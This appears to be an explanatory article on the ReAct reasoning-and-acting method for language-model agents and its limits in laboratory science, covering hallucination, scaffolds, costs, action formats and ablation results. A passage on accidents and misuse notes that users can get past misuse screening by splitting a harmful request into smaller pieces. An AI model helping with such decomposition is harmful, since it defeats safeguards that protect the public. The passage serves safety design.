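# The ReAct method of interleaved reasoning and tool use, and its limits in science

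## Language models, tools and the demands of scientific work

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a method for having a language model work through a task in steps. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, requests the use of a tool such as a search engine, reads what the tool returns, and reasons again using the result. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), at Princeton University and Google, introduced the method in *ReAct* in October 2022 and tested it on encyclopedia questions, fact-checking, a text game and a mock online shop. None of these tasks was scientific, but scientists adopted the method. In *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) cite several dozen scientific agents whose prompts prescribe a response format such as ReAct's, including systems for chemistry, biology and astronomy.

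### Language models and their errors

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it produces a probability for each possible next word, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(w₀, w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₀) · p(w₁ | w₀) · … · p(wₙ | w₀, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". To generate text, the program picks a likely next word, appends it and repeats. A neural network computes the probabilities, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts its training text well.

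The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. The context is everything the model can read at a given step, both the prompt and any text added since. It has a maximum length. Information about last week's experiment can influence the next word only if training stored it in the weights or someone put it in the context.

A prompt can include exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. They change what a model does without changing its weights, and small differences in them matter. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give an exemplar about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. When the exemplar gave only the answer, 11, a model answered 27 to a question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. When the exemplar also showed the arithmetic,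 the model showed its own and correctly answered 9. Including the reasoning in exemplars is called chain-of-thought prompting. It helped only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more; smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

The same team tried to find out why it works. To see whether the extra computation was enough, they had the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The model did about as well as with no reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. So writing out the steps before answering seems to help, at least on these arithmetic problems, though the steps can still be wrong. The team read 50 chains that had led one model to a wrong answer and found major errors of understanding or coherence in 54% of them.

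Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Part of their explanation is that some facts follow no statistical pattern, so a model that has rarely seen them in training cannot distinguish a true statement from a false one of the same form. Their proof predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer, and developers tune their models to do well on tests.

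*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes hallucination more broadly, as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge. One remedy is therefore to retrieve the evidence and put it in the model's context.

### Tools, agents and the program around the model

A language model needs a tool to fetch evidence. A tool is any software or equipment, such as a search engine or a pipetting robot, that an ordinary program can run at the model's request. The model produces only text, so its request, called an action, is also text. The program recognises the action, runs the tool and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's context. An agent is a language model that works this way over several steps, with each action depending on earlier observations. The full record of one run is called its trajectory.

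The scaffold is the ordinary program that writes the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the record and decides when to stop. The base model is the language model inside it. A builder can replace either one and keep the other, which makes it hard to say which one is responsible for a good result.

The division also matters for safety. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots, so a safe agent needs safe prompts, tools and surroundings as well as a safe model. A model's refusal of a harmful request in conversation is weak evidence that it would also refuse when controlling equipment such as a pump.

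### Where ReAct came from

Chain-of-thought prompting gave models a way to reason but not to act. Everything in the chain comes from the model's weights and the original question, so a fact invented early on can carry through to the answer with no outside source to check it against.

Other groups had built models that could act. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to research questions in a text-only web browser in *WebGPT*. At each step the model had to issue one command from a short list, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The program treated any other text as an invalid action, so the model could not write out its reasoning. Each step began with a fresh context, and the model's only memory was a summary of the state so far. Ordinary language models do not know these commands, so the team collected about 6,000 human demonstrations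 to teach them.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a language model helped choose a kitchen robot's actions by scoring skills from a fixed list, such as "find a sponge", rather than writing instructions. For each skill, the system multiplied the model's probability that it was a sensible next step by a separate estimate of the robot's chance of carrying it out from its current position. The robot performed the top-scoring skill, and the cycle repeated until "done" scored highest. Over 101 instructions, the system chose a valid plan 84% of the time, against 67% without the estimate of the robot's chance of success. The basic version involved no written reasoning, but in one variant the model wrote a line of explanation before the plan, and this variant could handle requests such as a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine. However,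 the language model might receive no information about a failed action, such as the robot dropping the sponge.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, added feedback to the prompt of a language model directing a robot: whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were in view, and what a person had replied. On a simulated task of putting blocks into bowls of the same colour, success rose from 56% when the prompt only listed objects to 82% when it also tracked which sub-goals the robot had reached. The second version also used chain-of-thought prompting, so the tracking may not account for the whole gain. On the task of moving every block to one side or corner of the table, both versions succeeded 30% of the time.

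Yao and colleagues name Inner Monologue as the closest earlier work, but they deny that it contains inner thoughts, since its text mostly restates the scene and what remains to be done. They let the model write free text between actions, so it could break a goal into parts, recall that desk lamps tend to be on desks, or note that a search had failed and reword it. They call such a passage a thought and formally define it as an action with no effect on the outside world. They taught the pattern with one to six examples, each a person's own trajectory through a task with their thoughts typed in. The thoughts improved results more on some tasks than on others.

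### Two meanings of the name

"ReAct" now refers to two things. The older is a text format, the ReAct prompt, which LangChain, a widely used software library for building agents, preserves in its function *create_react_agent*. The function's template has the model repeatedly write lines labelled Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation until it can write a Final Answer. The program searches this text for the name of a tool. By default, it also stops the model at the word "Observation", because the model might otherwise invent the tool's result. LangChain now describes this version as "older and not well-suited for production applications".

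In its newer sense, "ReAct" refers to a general pattern, the ReAct loop. The documentation for LangChain's *Function createAgent* describes it as a "production-ready ReAct" implementation. In LangChain's diagram of such a loop, the model returns tool calls, which are machine-readable requests separate from its prose. The program runs them, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no new ones. Google's *ReAct agent from scratch with Gemini 2.5 and LangGraph* builds the same loop from two steps, one that calls the model and one that runs the tools. Neither design requires the model to write a thought.

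A team that describes its scientific system as a ReAct agent may mean only that it calls tools in a loop, in which case its success is little evidence for the value of written reasoning. Similarly, if a program misreads badly formatted Action lines, the problem is with the prompt, and the loop may be fine.

### What science adds

Much scientific information comes in forms other than ordinary prose. Ren and colleagues point to molecular structures and biological sequences, where a small error can change the meaning entirely. In SMILES, a common notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, CCO is ethanol and COC is dimethyl ether, a flammable gas. Both strings are valid, so a format check would accept either one.

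Scientific errors are also hard to spot. A wrong catalogue number, or a wrong reaction yield from a single paper, looks as plausible as the right one, and a reader outside the specialty is unlikely to notice it. Like birthdays, these values follow no pattern and may appear in print only once. Kalai and colleagues did not test their argument on laboratory facts, but it seems likely to apply fairly strongly here.

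In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes an agentic scientific system, which plans and executes multi-step computational work, from an "AI Scientist", which must also revise its hypotheses in light of experimental results. King's example is Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each when the data came in. The ReAct loop has no such machinery, and nothing in the loop itself forces the model to revise a hypothesis. Each observation is added to the context, and the model may take account of it or continue with its original hypothesis.

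For physical experiments, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the conditions a system commands from those that occur and those that instruments observe. An agent might command 80 °C while the sample reaches 71 °C and a badly placed probe reads 79 °C. The agent would then have a false observation in its context, and could not discover the error by reasoning about it, however carefully. Laboratory actions also use up material and often cannot be undone. Unlike a failed web search, which wastes a few seconds, a failed reaction may use up the only sample. For now these problems affect a minority of systems, since most scientific agents work mainly with computation and simulation (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery*, 2025).

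Finally, some scientific knowledge is itself dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

### Three places to put a field's knowledge

Developers can adapt a general agent to a single field (domain adaptation) by changing its tools, the text supplied to the model, or the model's weights.

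Adding a tool is often the quickest way to extend what a system can do. Ahn and colleagues enabled SayCan to use drawers by adding drawer skills to its list, with an estimate of success for each and an example in the prompt. The language model then planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the drawer skills kept failing when chained together. Each new tool has its own error rate, which better planning does not lower.

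Supplied knowledge means instructions, manuals or search results that the scaffold places in the context. Ren and colleagues describe AutoLabs, whose prompts include vial sizes and advice to cap volatile solvents, and Coscientist, a chemistry agent that looks up technical documentation before it uses an instrument. People can read and correct this text more easily than a model's weights. But it takes up limited space in the context, and the model may not follow it.

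The third route is to train the model further, on examples from the field or on a reward for good results, so that the knowledge is stored in its weights. WebGPT took this route by training on demonstrations. Further training frees space in the context and can teach habits that are hard to put into instructions, but it requires collecting the data and training again when the field or the equipment changes. Many agents combine routes, so anyone comparing two agents should establish which routes each one used before drawing conclusions about ReAct.

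### Accidents and misuse

A scientific agent can cause harm by accident or through deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction for AI in general, placing biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and reliability failures under malfunctions. It adds that agents make malfunctions more dangerous because people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure causes harm.

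In an accident, the goal is legitimate but the execution goes wrong. For example, the agent might overheat a solvent or send a robot arm into a rack of open tubes. Preventing accidents requires an execution gate, a check outside the model's control that every instrument command must pass before it runs. The gate requires information about the vessel's temperature limit and current contents, but not the user's identity or reason for wanting the product.

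In deliberate misuse, every command may be within limits and the procedure may go exactly to plan, but the product is harmful. Misuse screening therefore examines the request, the substance or the biological sequence. It has to look across steps as well as at each one, because users can sometimes get past safeguards by breaking a harmful request into smaller pieces. Passing a check for accidents is almost no evidence that a request would pass a check for misuse, or the reverse. A student who innocently asks for a reaction that gives off a toxic gas needs protection from accidents, but misuse screening may have trouble distinguishing the student from a poisoner.

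The original ReAct experiments needed neither check. Yao and colleagues warned that connecting a language model to outside systems could lead to harmful actions, and they reduced the risk by excluding such actions. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases in the mock shop were not real. A laboratory agent whose job includes dispensing acid cannot be restricted in this way.

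## Running the loop of thought, action and observation

A laboratory agent that dispenses acid runs much the same loop as an agent that reads Wikipedia. Suppose a chemist wants an agent to identify the one unknown metal ion, or cation, in a colourless solution. The agent can look up reference material and request simple tests, which a person carries out.

### The formal definition

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A of permitted actions. It chooses by a policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in the context cₜ. The context is the history so far:

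cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In ReAct the language model itself serves as the policy. For the Wikipedia experiments, A contained three kinds of action:

- search[entity] returned the first five sentences of the page with that name or, if there was no such page, the names of five similar ones.
- lookup[string] returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
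- finish[answer] submitted an answer and ended the run.

The chemist's agent needs a fourth, test[procedure], which sends an instruction to the bench and returns what the person there sees.

ReAct enlarges the set of actions to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible passages of language. An action from L is a thought. It returns no observation, so the two kinds of action change the context differently:

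after a thought âₜ: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

after a tool action aₜ: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

A thought can therefore affect later steps only if it is in the context when the model chooses them, so it has no further influence once the program deletes it. The definition also doesn't require a thought to be true or the next action to follow from it.

Because L is unlimited, an agent could hardly learn from scratch which sentences would be useful to write. Yao and colleagues therefore used a very large model that already wrote fluent English.

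*ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), the released ReAct code, separates thoughts from actions less cleanly. In the household text game, a thought begins with "think:". The program sends it to the game like any other command, then replaces the game's reply with "OK." The thought had no effect on the game, presumably because the game didn't recognise it as a command. A laboratory program should remove the thoughts before it sends anything to an instrument.

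Thoughts can be dense, coming before every action, or sparse. Yao and colleagues used dense thoughts for questions and fact-checking. For the game and the mock shop, where a task could take dozens of actions, they used sparse thoughts and left their timing to the model. In one of the game's exemplars, where the player has to find an apple, an opening thought lists the likely places, and the next thought comes ten actions later, after the player has taken an apple from the rubbish bin. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes a trajectory as repeated triples of thought, action and observation, which fits only dense thoughts.

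Dense thoughts suit the task of identifying an unknown ion, since each result changes which test is worth doing next. Sparse thoughts would probably be enough for a titration, in which the agent keeps adding the same small volume until the colour changes.

### Identifying the cation

Here is an invented run on the chemist's sample. The chemistry is the standard first stage of a teaching scheme for unknown cations.

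| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few metal chlorides are insoluble, so dilute hydrochloric acid is a good first test. | test[add dilute HCl] | A white precipitate forms. |
| 2 | That leaves silver, lead or mercury(I). I need a property that separates them. | search[Lead(II) chloride] | Five sentences describing a white solid that is poorly soluble in water. |
| 3 | The opening doesn't mention temperature. | lookup[hot water] | A sentence stating that the solid dissolves much better in hot water than in cold. |
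| 4 | Silver and mercury(I) chlorides stay solid in hot water, so heating should single out lead. | test[warm the precipitate in water] | The precipitate dissolves. |
| 5 | This points to lead. | finish[lead(II)] | None. The run ends. |

Each action depends on the observation before it. If the acid had produced no precipitate, the search in turn 2 would have been pointless. In turn 3, the model recovers from an uninformative result that it could not have planned for.

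The fourth thought combines information from two sources. The behaviour of lead chloride comes from the lookup, but the claim about silver and mercury comes from the model's weights, and no observation in the trajectory supports it. The claim happens to be correct, but a false one would have looked the same, and the model would have been just as likely to act on it.

The answer is also less certain than it looks. Thallium(I) chloride is also white and much more soluble in hot water than in cold. Teaching schemes usually omit thallium because it is rare and very poisonous, and the second thought omits it too. Dilute sulfuric acid would distinguish the two metals, since lead sulfate precipitates and thallium(I) sulfate mostly stays dissolved. But the loop doesn't require the model to check whether its list of candidates is complete.

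### One turn as the program runs it

Suppose the chemist is on turn 3 and uses Yao's question-answering code with the extra action added. The program first builds the prompt from an instruction that describes the actions, six exemplars, the question, and the full text of turns 1 and 2. It then adds the label "Thought 3:" at the end, and the model continues from there.

The program stops the model as soon as it starts to write "Observation 3:", as in LangChain's template. Otherwise the model might invent the observation, such as reporting that a precipitate dissolved on heating when nobody had heated it.

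The program then parses the reply, meaning that it splits the text into parts it can use. Whatever comes before the label "Action 3:" is the thought, and whatever comes after it is the action. If the label is missing, the program keeps the first line as the thought and calls the model again for the action alone. This can happen simply because a thought ran too long, as the code cuts off every reply at 100 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read text and providers charge for it.)

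The program then runs the lookup, adds the thought, the action and the returned sentence to the prompt, and moves on to turn 4. The run ends when the model writes a finish action. If the model has not done so after seven turns, the program ends the run and submits an empty answer.

Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven turns for questions and five for fact-checking because further turns did not improve the results. Of the runs that answered a question correctly, only 0.84% took all seven. That limit suits short questions about encyclopedia pages. But a full scheme for identifying unknown cations has several more groups of metals to work through, and the limit would stop many sound analyses before they finished.

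A limit is still necessary because the loop can get stuck. Yao and colleagues often saw the model repeat its previous thought and action without escaping. They suspected this happened because the model always chose the most probable next word. Newer systems check for repetition directly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a loop with both a detector for repeated steps and a limit on iterations. In a laboratory, such a detector must allow for deliberate repetition, such as measuring the same sample three times to estimate the error.

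*MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a web-search agent whose run ends if the model's reply marks the task as finished with a stated confidence above 0.7, if two tool calls in a row fail, if the context grows too long, or after six iterations. If the program can't parse the model's reply, it runs a web search by default. That is reasonable for an agent that only searches, but a program that controls a pump should respond to an unreadable command by doing nothing and returning an error.

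Current models structure their replies differently. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divides a reply into thinking tokens, message tokens and tool-call tokens, any of which may be absent. A thought can appear in the thinking or in the message, and developers now train models to reason between calls without exemplars. Whether the thought stays in the context depends on the scaffold. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an agent called ReAct-FC that keeps the model's reasoning along with the rest of the history. If a scaffold instead discards the reasoning after each call, a thought can guide the action in the same reply but cannot support later ones, as the formal definition assumes it can.

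### What the loop costs to read

Each call to the model starts afresh, so the program has to send the whole context every time. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 500. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 2,500 and the tenth 6,500. For n turns, a prompt of P tokens and s tokens added per turn, the total is:

nP + s · n(n − 1)/2

The model reads 42,500 tokens over ten turns and 712,500 over fifty. Running five times as many turns requires almost seventeen times as much reading because the second term grows with the square of n.

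Caching lowers the price of this rereading. The provider stores the results of processing a text and reuses them when the next call begins with exactly the same text, so only the new tokens at the end need full processing. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that providers charge 5 to 10% of the normal input price for cached text. The table counts a cached token as a tenth of a new one and excludes the separate charge for text the model writes.

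| Turns | Tokens read | Equivalent in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 42,500 | 10,100 |
| 50 | 712,500 | 95,100 |

Caching makes the fifty-turn run more than seven times cheaper to read, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. Park and colleagues studied real sessions of people using commercial coding agents and found that rereading old context made up as much as 73% of the total cost in the longest sessions.

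Whether these costs matter depends on the work. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the fifty-turn run costs about $1.57 to read without caching and $0.15 with it. Either sum is trivial next to the cost of reagents and a chemist's time. But for a computational agent that screens 10,000 molecules with one such run each, the total is roughly $15,700 without caching and $1,500 with it.

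Real prompts also tend to be longer than 2,000 tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with 4,100 tokens of instructions and 8,700 tokens describing its 18 tools. With that prompt, the model would read 150,500 tokens over the ten-turn run instead of 42,500. Giving an agent a long instrument manual at the start likewise adds the manual's tokens to every turn, and the user pays for them each time.

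A builder can also reduce the number of calls by letting the model request several independent actions in one reply. The program runs them all before the next call, so the model rereads the context only once. The chemist's agent could ask to test three portions of the sample at the same time, each with a different reagent. This would save two calls but use three times as much sample. The agent could not request the acid test and the heating together, because heating makes sense only if the acid test gives a precipitate.

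### Shortening the context

Even when rereading is efficient, a long run eventually fills the context. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces older turns with a summary or deletes parts of them. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) gives a typical prompt for having a model summarise the original request, the early progress and whatever a reader needs to understand the recent turns, which stay in full.

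Much of the old material does go unused. Park and colleagues found that, in their coding and document-search tasks, the agent later used only 27% of the tokens in the tools' output and never used 36% of the outputs at all. But it is hard to know in advance which parts will matter. In the cation run, a summary might record that "the chloride test was positive" and drop the colour of the precipitate. If a later test result was inconsistent with lead, the model would need that colour to reconsider.

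Compaction also interferes with caching. The cache works only up to the first token that has changed, so after an edit the provider has to process everything that follows the edit again at full price. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, worked out when a deletion is worthwhile. Let B be the number of tokens removed, S the number of tokens after the cut, R the number of calls still to come, and c the price of a cached token relative to a new one. The deletion saves money if:

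R · c · B > (1 − c) · S

In their example, an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, with c at 0.1. The deletion costs 4,500 token-equivalents at once and saves 100 on each later call, so it takes 45 calls to break even. Large, early cuts break even much sooner. If the fifty-turn agent drops its first 14 turns before its twentieth call and keeps the latest five, it removes 7,000 tokens with only 2,500 after them. By the same formula, it breaks even by the fourth call after the cut.

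The formula assumes that the agent behaves the same way after the cut, but Yang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They ran open models more than 20,000 times, mostly on software repair. One common policy hides every observation except the latest ten. From the eleventh observation on, it changes the prompt in a new place at every turn, which breaks the cache each time. When cached tokens cost as much as new ones, this policy saved 19% and 25% on two models. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it made the same models 116% and 87% more expensive. Hiding old observations in batches, and only when this was worthwhile according to the formula, reduced the extra cost to 2 or 3% but didn't eliminate it, partly because agents missing information took more steps.

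Summaries written by a model also had mixed results. At the same cache price, they raised the cost by 22% and 28% for two models and lowered it by 19% for a third, but the third model then fixed 7.8 percentage points fewer bugs.

These figures come from software tasks, and a laboratory run with fewer but longer observations could differ. Still, saving money looks like a weak reason to compact a scientific agent's context. The better reason is that the run would otherwise not fit. In that case it makes sense to cut rarely and in large blocks, and to keep the complete trajectory in a file outside the context, so that the model or a chemist who doubts the answer can look up details such as the colour of the precipitate.

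### Three ways to write an action

The original ReAct agent wrote its actions as free text. Builders now have two main alternatives, structured tool calls and executable code. Here is the heating step in each format, with the acid test included in the code version:

```
Free text:
Action: test[warm the precipitate in water to 90 °C]

Structured call:
{"name": "warm", "arguments": {"sample": "A1", "temperature_c": 90}}

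Code:
result = add_hcl("A1")
if result.precipitate == "white":
    print(warm("A1", temperature_c=90))
```

Free text works with any model that can imitate an example, and a person can read it without training. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent that wrote its actions as text up to a stop marker also used fewer tokens than one using the model's own tool-calling interface. The main weakness of free text is that it can be parsed wrongly, especially in chemistry, where some names contain square brackets. A parser that reads up to the first closing bracket would turn lookup[benzo[a]pyrene] into a search for "benzo[a". The instruction may also be too vague to carry out, since the format doesn't require the model to specify the sample.

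With structured calls, the builder gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model's interface passes each call to the program as data, usually in the JSON format, so the program can easily check that a temperature is present and is a number. Checking the format doesn't show whether 90 is the right temperature or A1 is the right sample.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, measured how often models get the content right. They gave 14 models 309 tasks from a standard test of tool use and counted a task as correct only if every call and argument was correct. With structured calls, the models got between 67% and 86% of the tasks right. Claude Sonnet 5 also began to leave out calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so an agent making a separate call for each well could run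 into this limit. A tool that accepts instructions for the whole plate would avoid it.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced CodeAct, in which the model writes a Python program as its action and reads the program's output as the observation. A single action can contain loops, conditions and calls to existing software packages. CodeAct matched or outperformed text and JSON actions for most of the models tested. At best, it raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and needed 30% fewer actions. Code actions suit computational science well because much of the work already consists of running Python packages. Biomni, a biomedical agent, writes its actions as code.

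Patel and colleagues found that 11 of their 14 models did at least as well with code as with structured calls, but three older ones scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. Those three wrote the symbol for a line break where the program needed an actual line break, so any script longer than one line crashed.

When a script controls laboratory equipment, a crash halfway through is worse than a crash at the start. If the heating command fails after the acid has gone in, running the corrected script from the top adds the acid again. Each command that changes something physical should record that it has run, so that a second attempt can skip it.

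A script also commits the agent to several actions before it has read the result of the first. The short program above handles only a white precipitate. If the precipitate were yellow, the program would print nothing, which would show only that the condition had failed. Patel and colleagues report that code gained up to 15 points on chains of calls where each call needs the result of the one before. However, their tools were stand-ins that returned no real results, so the model filled in the intermediate values from its own knowledge and passed them on. That works for the area of a square, but an agent that did the same with the unknown sample would be inventing the observation, which the original program prevented by stopping generation at the word "Observation". The gain on chains is therefore poor evidence for using long scripts at the bench.

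All three formats are still in use. Patel and colleagues describe structured JSON calls as the dominant interface in deployed agents. *DeReAct* (2026) uses a text prompt that requires exactly one thought and one action per reply. Code is the standard interface in OpenHands, a platform for software agents, according to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026). That paper also cites reports from Anthropic and Cloudflare that models use far fewer tokens when they call outside tools through code.

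Many systems mix the formats. A coding agent, for example, often runs code through a structured tool call whose only argument is a command or script. *CausalGame* (2026) combines structured calls with the older practice of written reasoning. Before each turn, the program inserts an instruction for the model to explain what it observed, what its hypothesis is and why it is taking the next action.

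For strong models, the choice of scaffold now seems to matter less for accuracy than the choice of model. Ou and colleagues tested nine models in five scaffolds on sorting scattered records into folders. Average scores differed by about 27 points between models, while each scaffold's average effect was under one point. Park and colleagues gave models a bare ReAct loop with no system prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for submitting the result. On 100 software tasks, this loop was about as accurate as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could cost twice as much to run. Neither comparison isolates the action format, since the scaffolds also differed in their tools and instructions. Corral, a framework for testing scientific agents, more directly compares actions written as text with structured calls, and does so on scientific tasks.

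If the formats are similarly accurate, someone building a laboratory agent can choose the one that is easiest to check before an action runs. That favours structured calls for instruments, because a program can read the sample and temperature directly from the request. Code is a better fit for calculations, where rerunning a faulty script usually takes only a few seconds.

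## Deciding whether the written thoughts help

After choosing how an agent writes its actions, a builder still has to decide whether it should also write thoughts, since these add tokens and delay to every turn. The direct way to test whether thoughts help is to run the same agent with and without them.

### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights. They wrote one set of worked examples for each task and made the other prompts by deleting parts of it. Deleting the thoughts gave an acting-only prompt, deleting the actions and observations gave a chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting all three gave a prompt for a direct answer. Differences in score should therefore come from the deleted parts rather than from better examples.

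The ReAct paper tested question answering on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official one exactly. The paper tested fact-checking on FEVER, where the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little to tell. It also tested voting, in which the model wrote 21 chains of thought and submitted the most common answer, and two ways of combining the vote with ReAct.

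| Method | HotpotQA (% correct) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct ran out of turns | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, then ReAct if under half the chains agreed | 34.2 | 64.6 |

The thoughts added only 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER compared with acting alone. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory without reasoning. The search tool may be partly responsible, since Yao and colleagues deliberately made it weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look up. The combinations did best, and they needed only 3 to 5 chains of thought to match the vote over 21. Systems that other researchers had trained for each task still scored far higher,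 at 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER.

Thoughts made more difference in long tasks. In ALFWorld, the household text game, Yao and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on 134 games. The best ReAct version succeeded in 71% of them, against 45% for the best acting-only version. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst version, at 48%, beat the best acting-only version. Without thoughts, the agent often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done. In WebShop, the mock online shop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement for 40.0% of 500 instructions, against 30.1% for acting only and 59.6% for expert human shoppers.

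The content of the thoughts mattered too. Yao and colleagues wrote another ALFWorld prompt in the style of Inner Monologue, with thoughts that covered only the goal and the current sub-goal, not when a sub-goal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best version of this prompt succeeded in 53% of games.

These gains also depended on model size. In PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four basic prompts on HotpotQA, but further training on ReAct trajectories made it the best.

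### How the failures differed

Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each of ReAct and chain-of-thought to see why the two methods scored so similarly on HotpotQA. Hallucinated reasoning or facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including runs that got stuck in a loop, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

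The remaining failures, 29% of ReAct's and 28% of chain-of-thought's, were correct answers that did not match the official wording. If the samples are representative, both methods answered nearly half the questions correctly. With that much error in the scoring, a gap of one or two points is little evidence that one method is better.

ReAct did not eliminate hallucination either. Of the runs that reached a correct answer, 6% of ReAct's contained hallucinated reasoning or facts, compared with 14% of chain-of-thought's. A search tool can catch an unsupported claim, such as the one about silver and mercury(I) in the cation run, only if the model uses it to check that claim.

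For scientific work this still looks like a good trade, since a program can catch a loop much more easily than an invented solubility.

### A challenge from the same household game

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for the results on ALFWorld. They took the released ReAct prompts, changed one feature of the exemplars at a time, and ran them on four models that were newer than PaLM. The main changes were:

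- **Guidance first.** All the thoughts in an exemplar move to a single block at the start, before any action.
- **Placebo.** A stock prompting phrase with no information about the task replaces each thought.
- **Mistakes.** The exemplars show two invalid actions and the game's reply, "Nothing happens", instead of guidance on what to do next.
- **Unrelated exemplars.** Both exemplars come from a different type of task in the same game, such as examining an object when the new task is to put one somewhere.

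| Model | Original ReAct (% success) | Guidance first | Placebo | Mistakes | Unrelated exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 6.6 |

For the three GPT models, moving the guidance to the start raised success by 17 to 20 points, so alternating thoughts with actions apparently hurt performance. Placebo thoughts worked about as well as real ones, or better. The models did need an example similar to the task. With two unrelated exemplars, no model succeeded in more than 7% of games. Replacing object names in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5-Instruct improved slightly. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were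 mostly imitating the nearest example rather than reasoning about the task.

Claude Opus, which did best with the original prompt, doesn't fit this account so well. Its success rate fell from 56.6% to 50% with the guidance first, and to 30% with placebo thoughts. To save money, Verma and colleagues ran Claude Opus and GPT-4 on only 60 games, so the fall to 50% is a difference of four games and could easily be chance. The fall to 30% is a difference of 16 games and is harder to dismiss. The content of the thoughts therefore seems to have mattered for at least one of the four models.

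Another reason for caution is that an agent that writes all its guidance first still writes thoughts, so that change tests when thoughts should come, not whether they help. The game also suits a plan made in advance, because finding a spray bottle mostly means checking the likely places in turn. In the cation run, by contrast, each test depended on the last result.

The scores are also oddly low. GPT-4 succeeded in 23% of games, while the older PaLM had succeeded in at least 48% with the same method. Many of the models' commands were invalid. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed a thought with an invalid action 80% of the time. Some of the changes may have helped by making valid commands easier to write, with little effect on planning.

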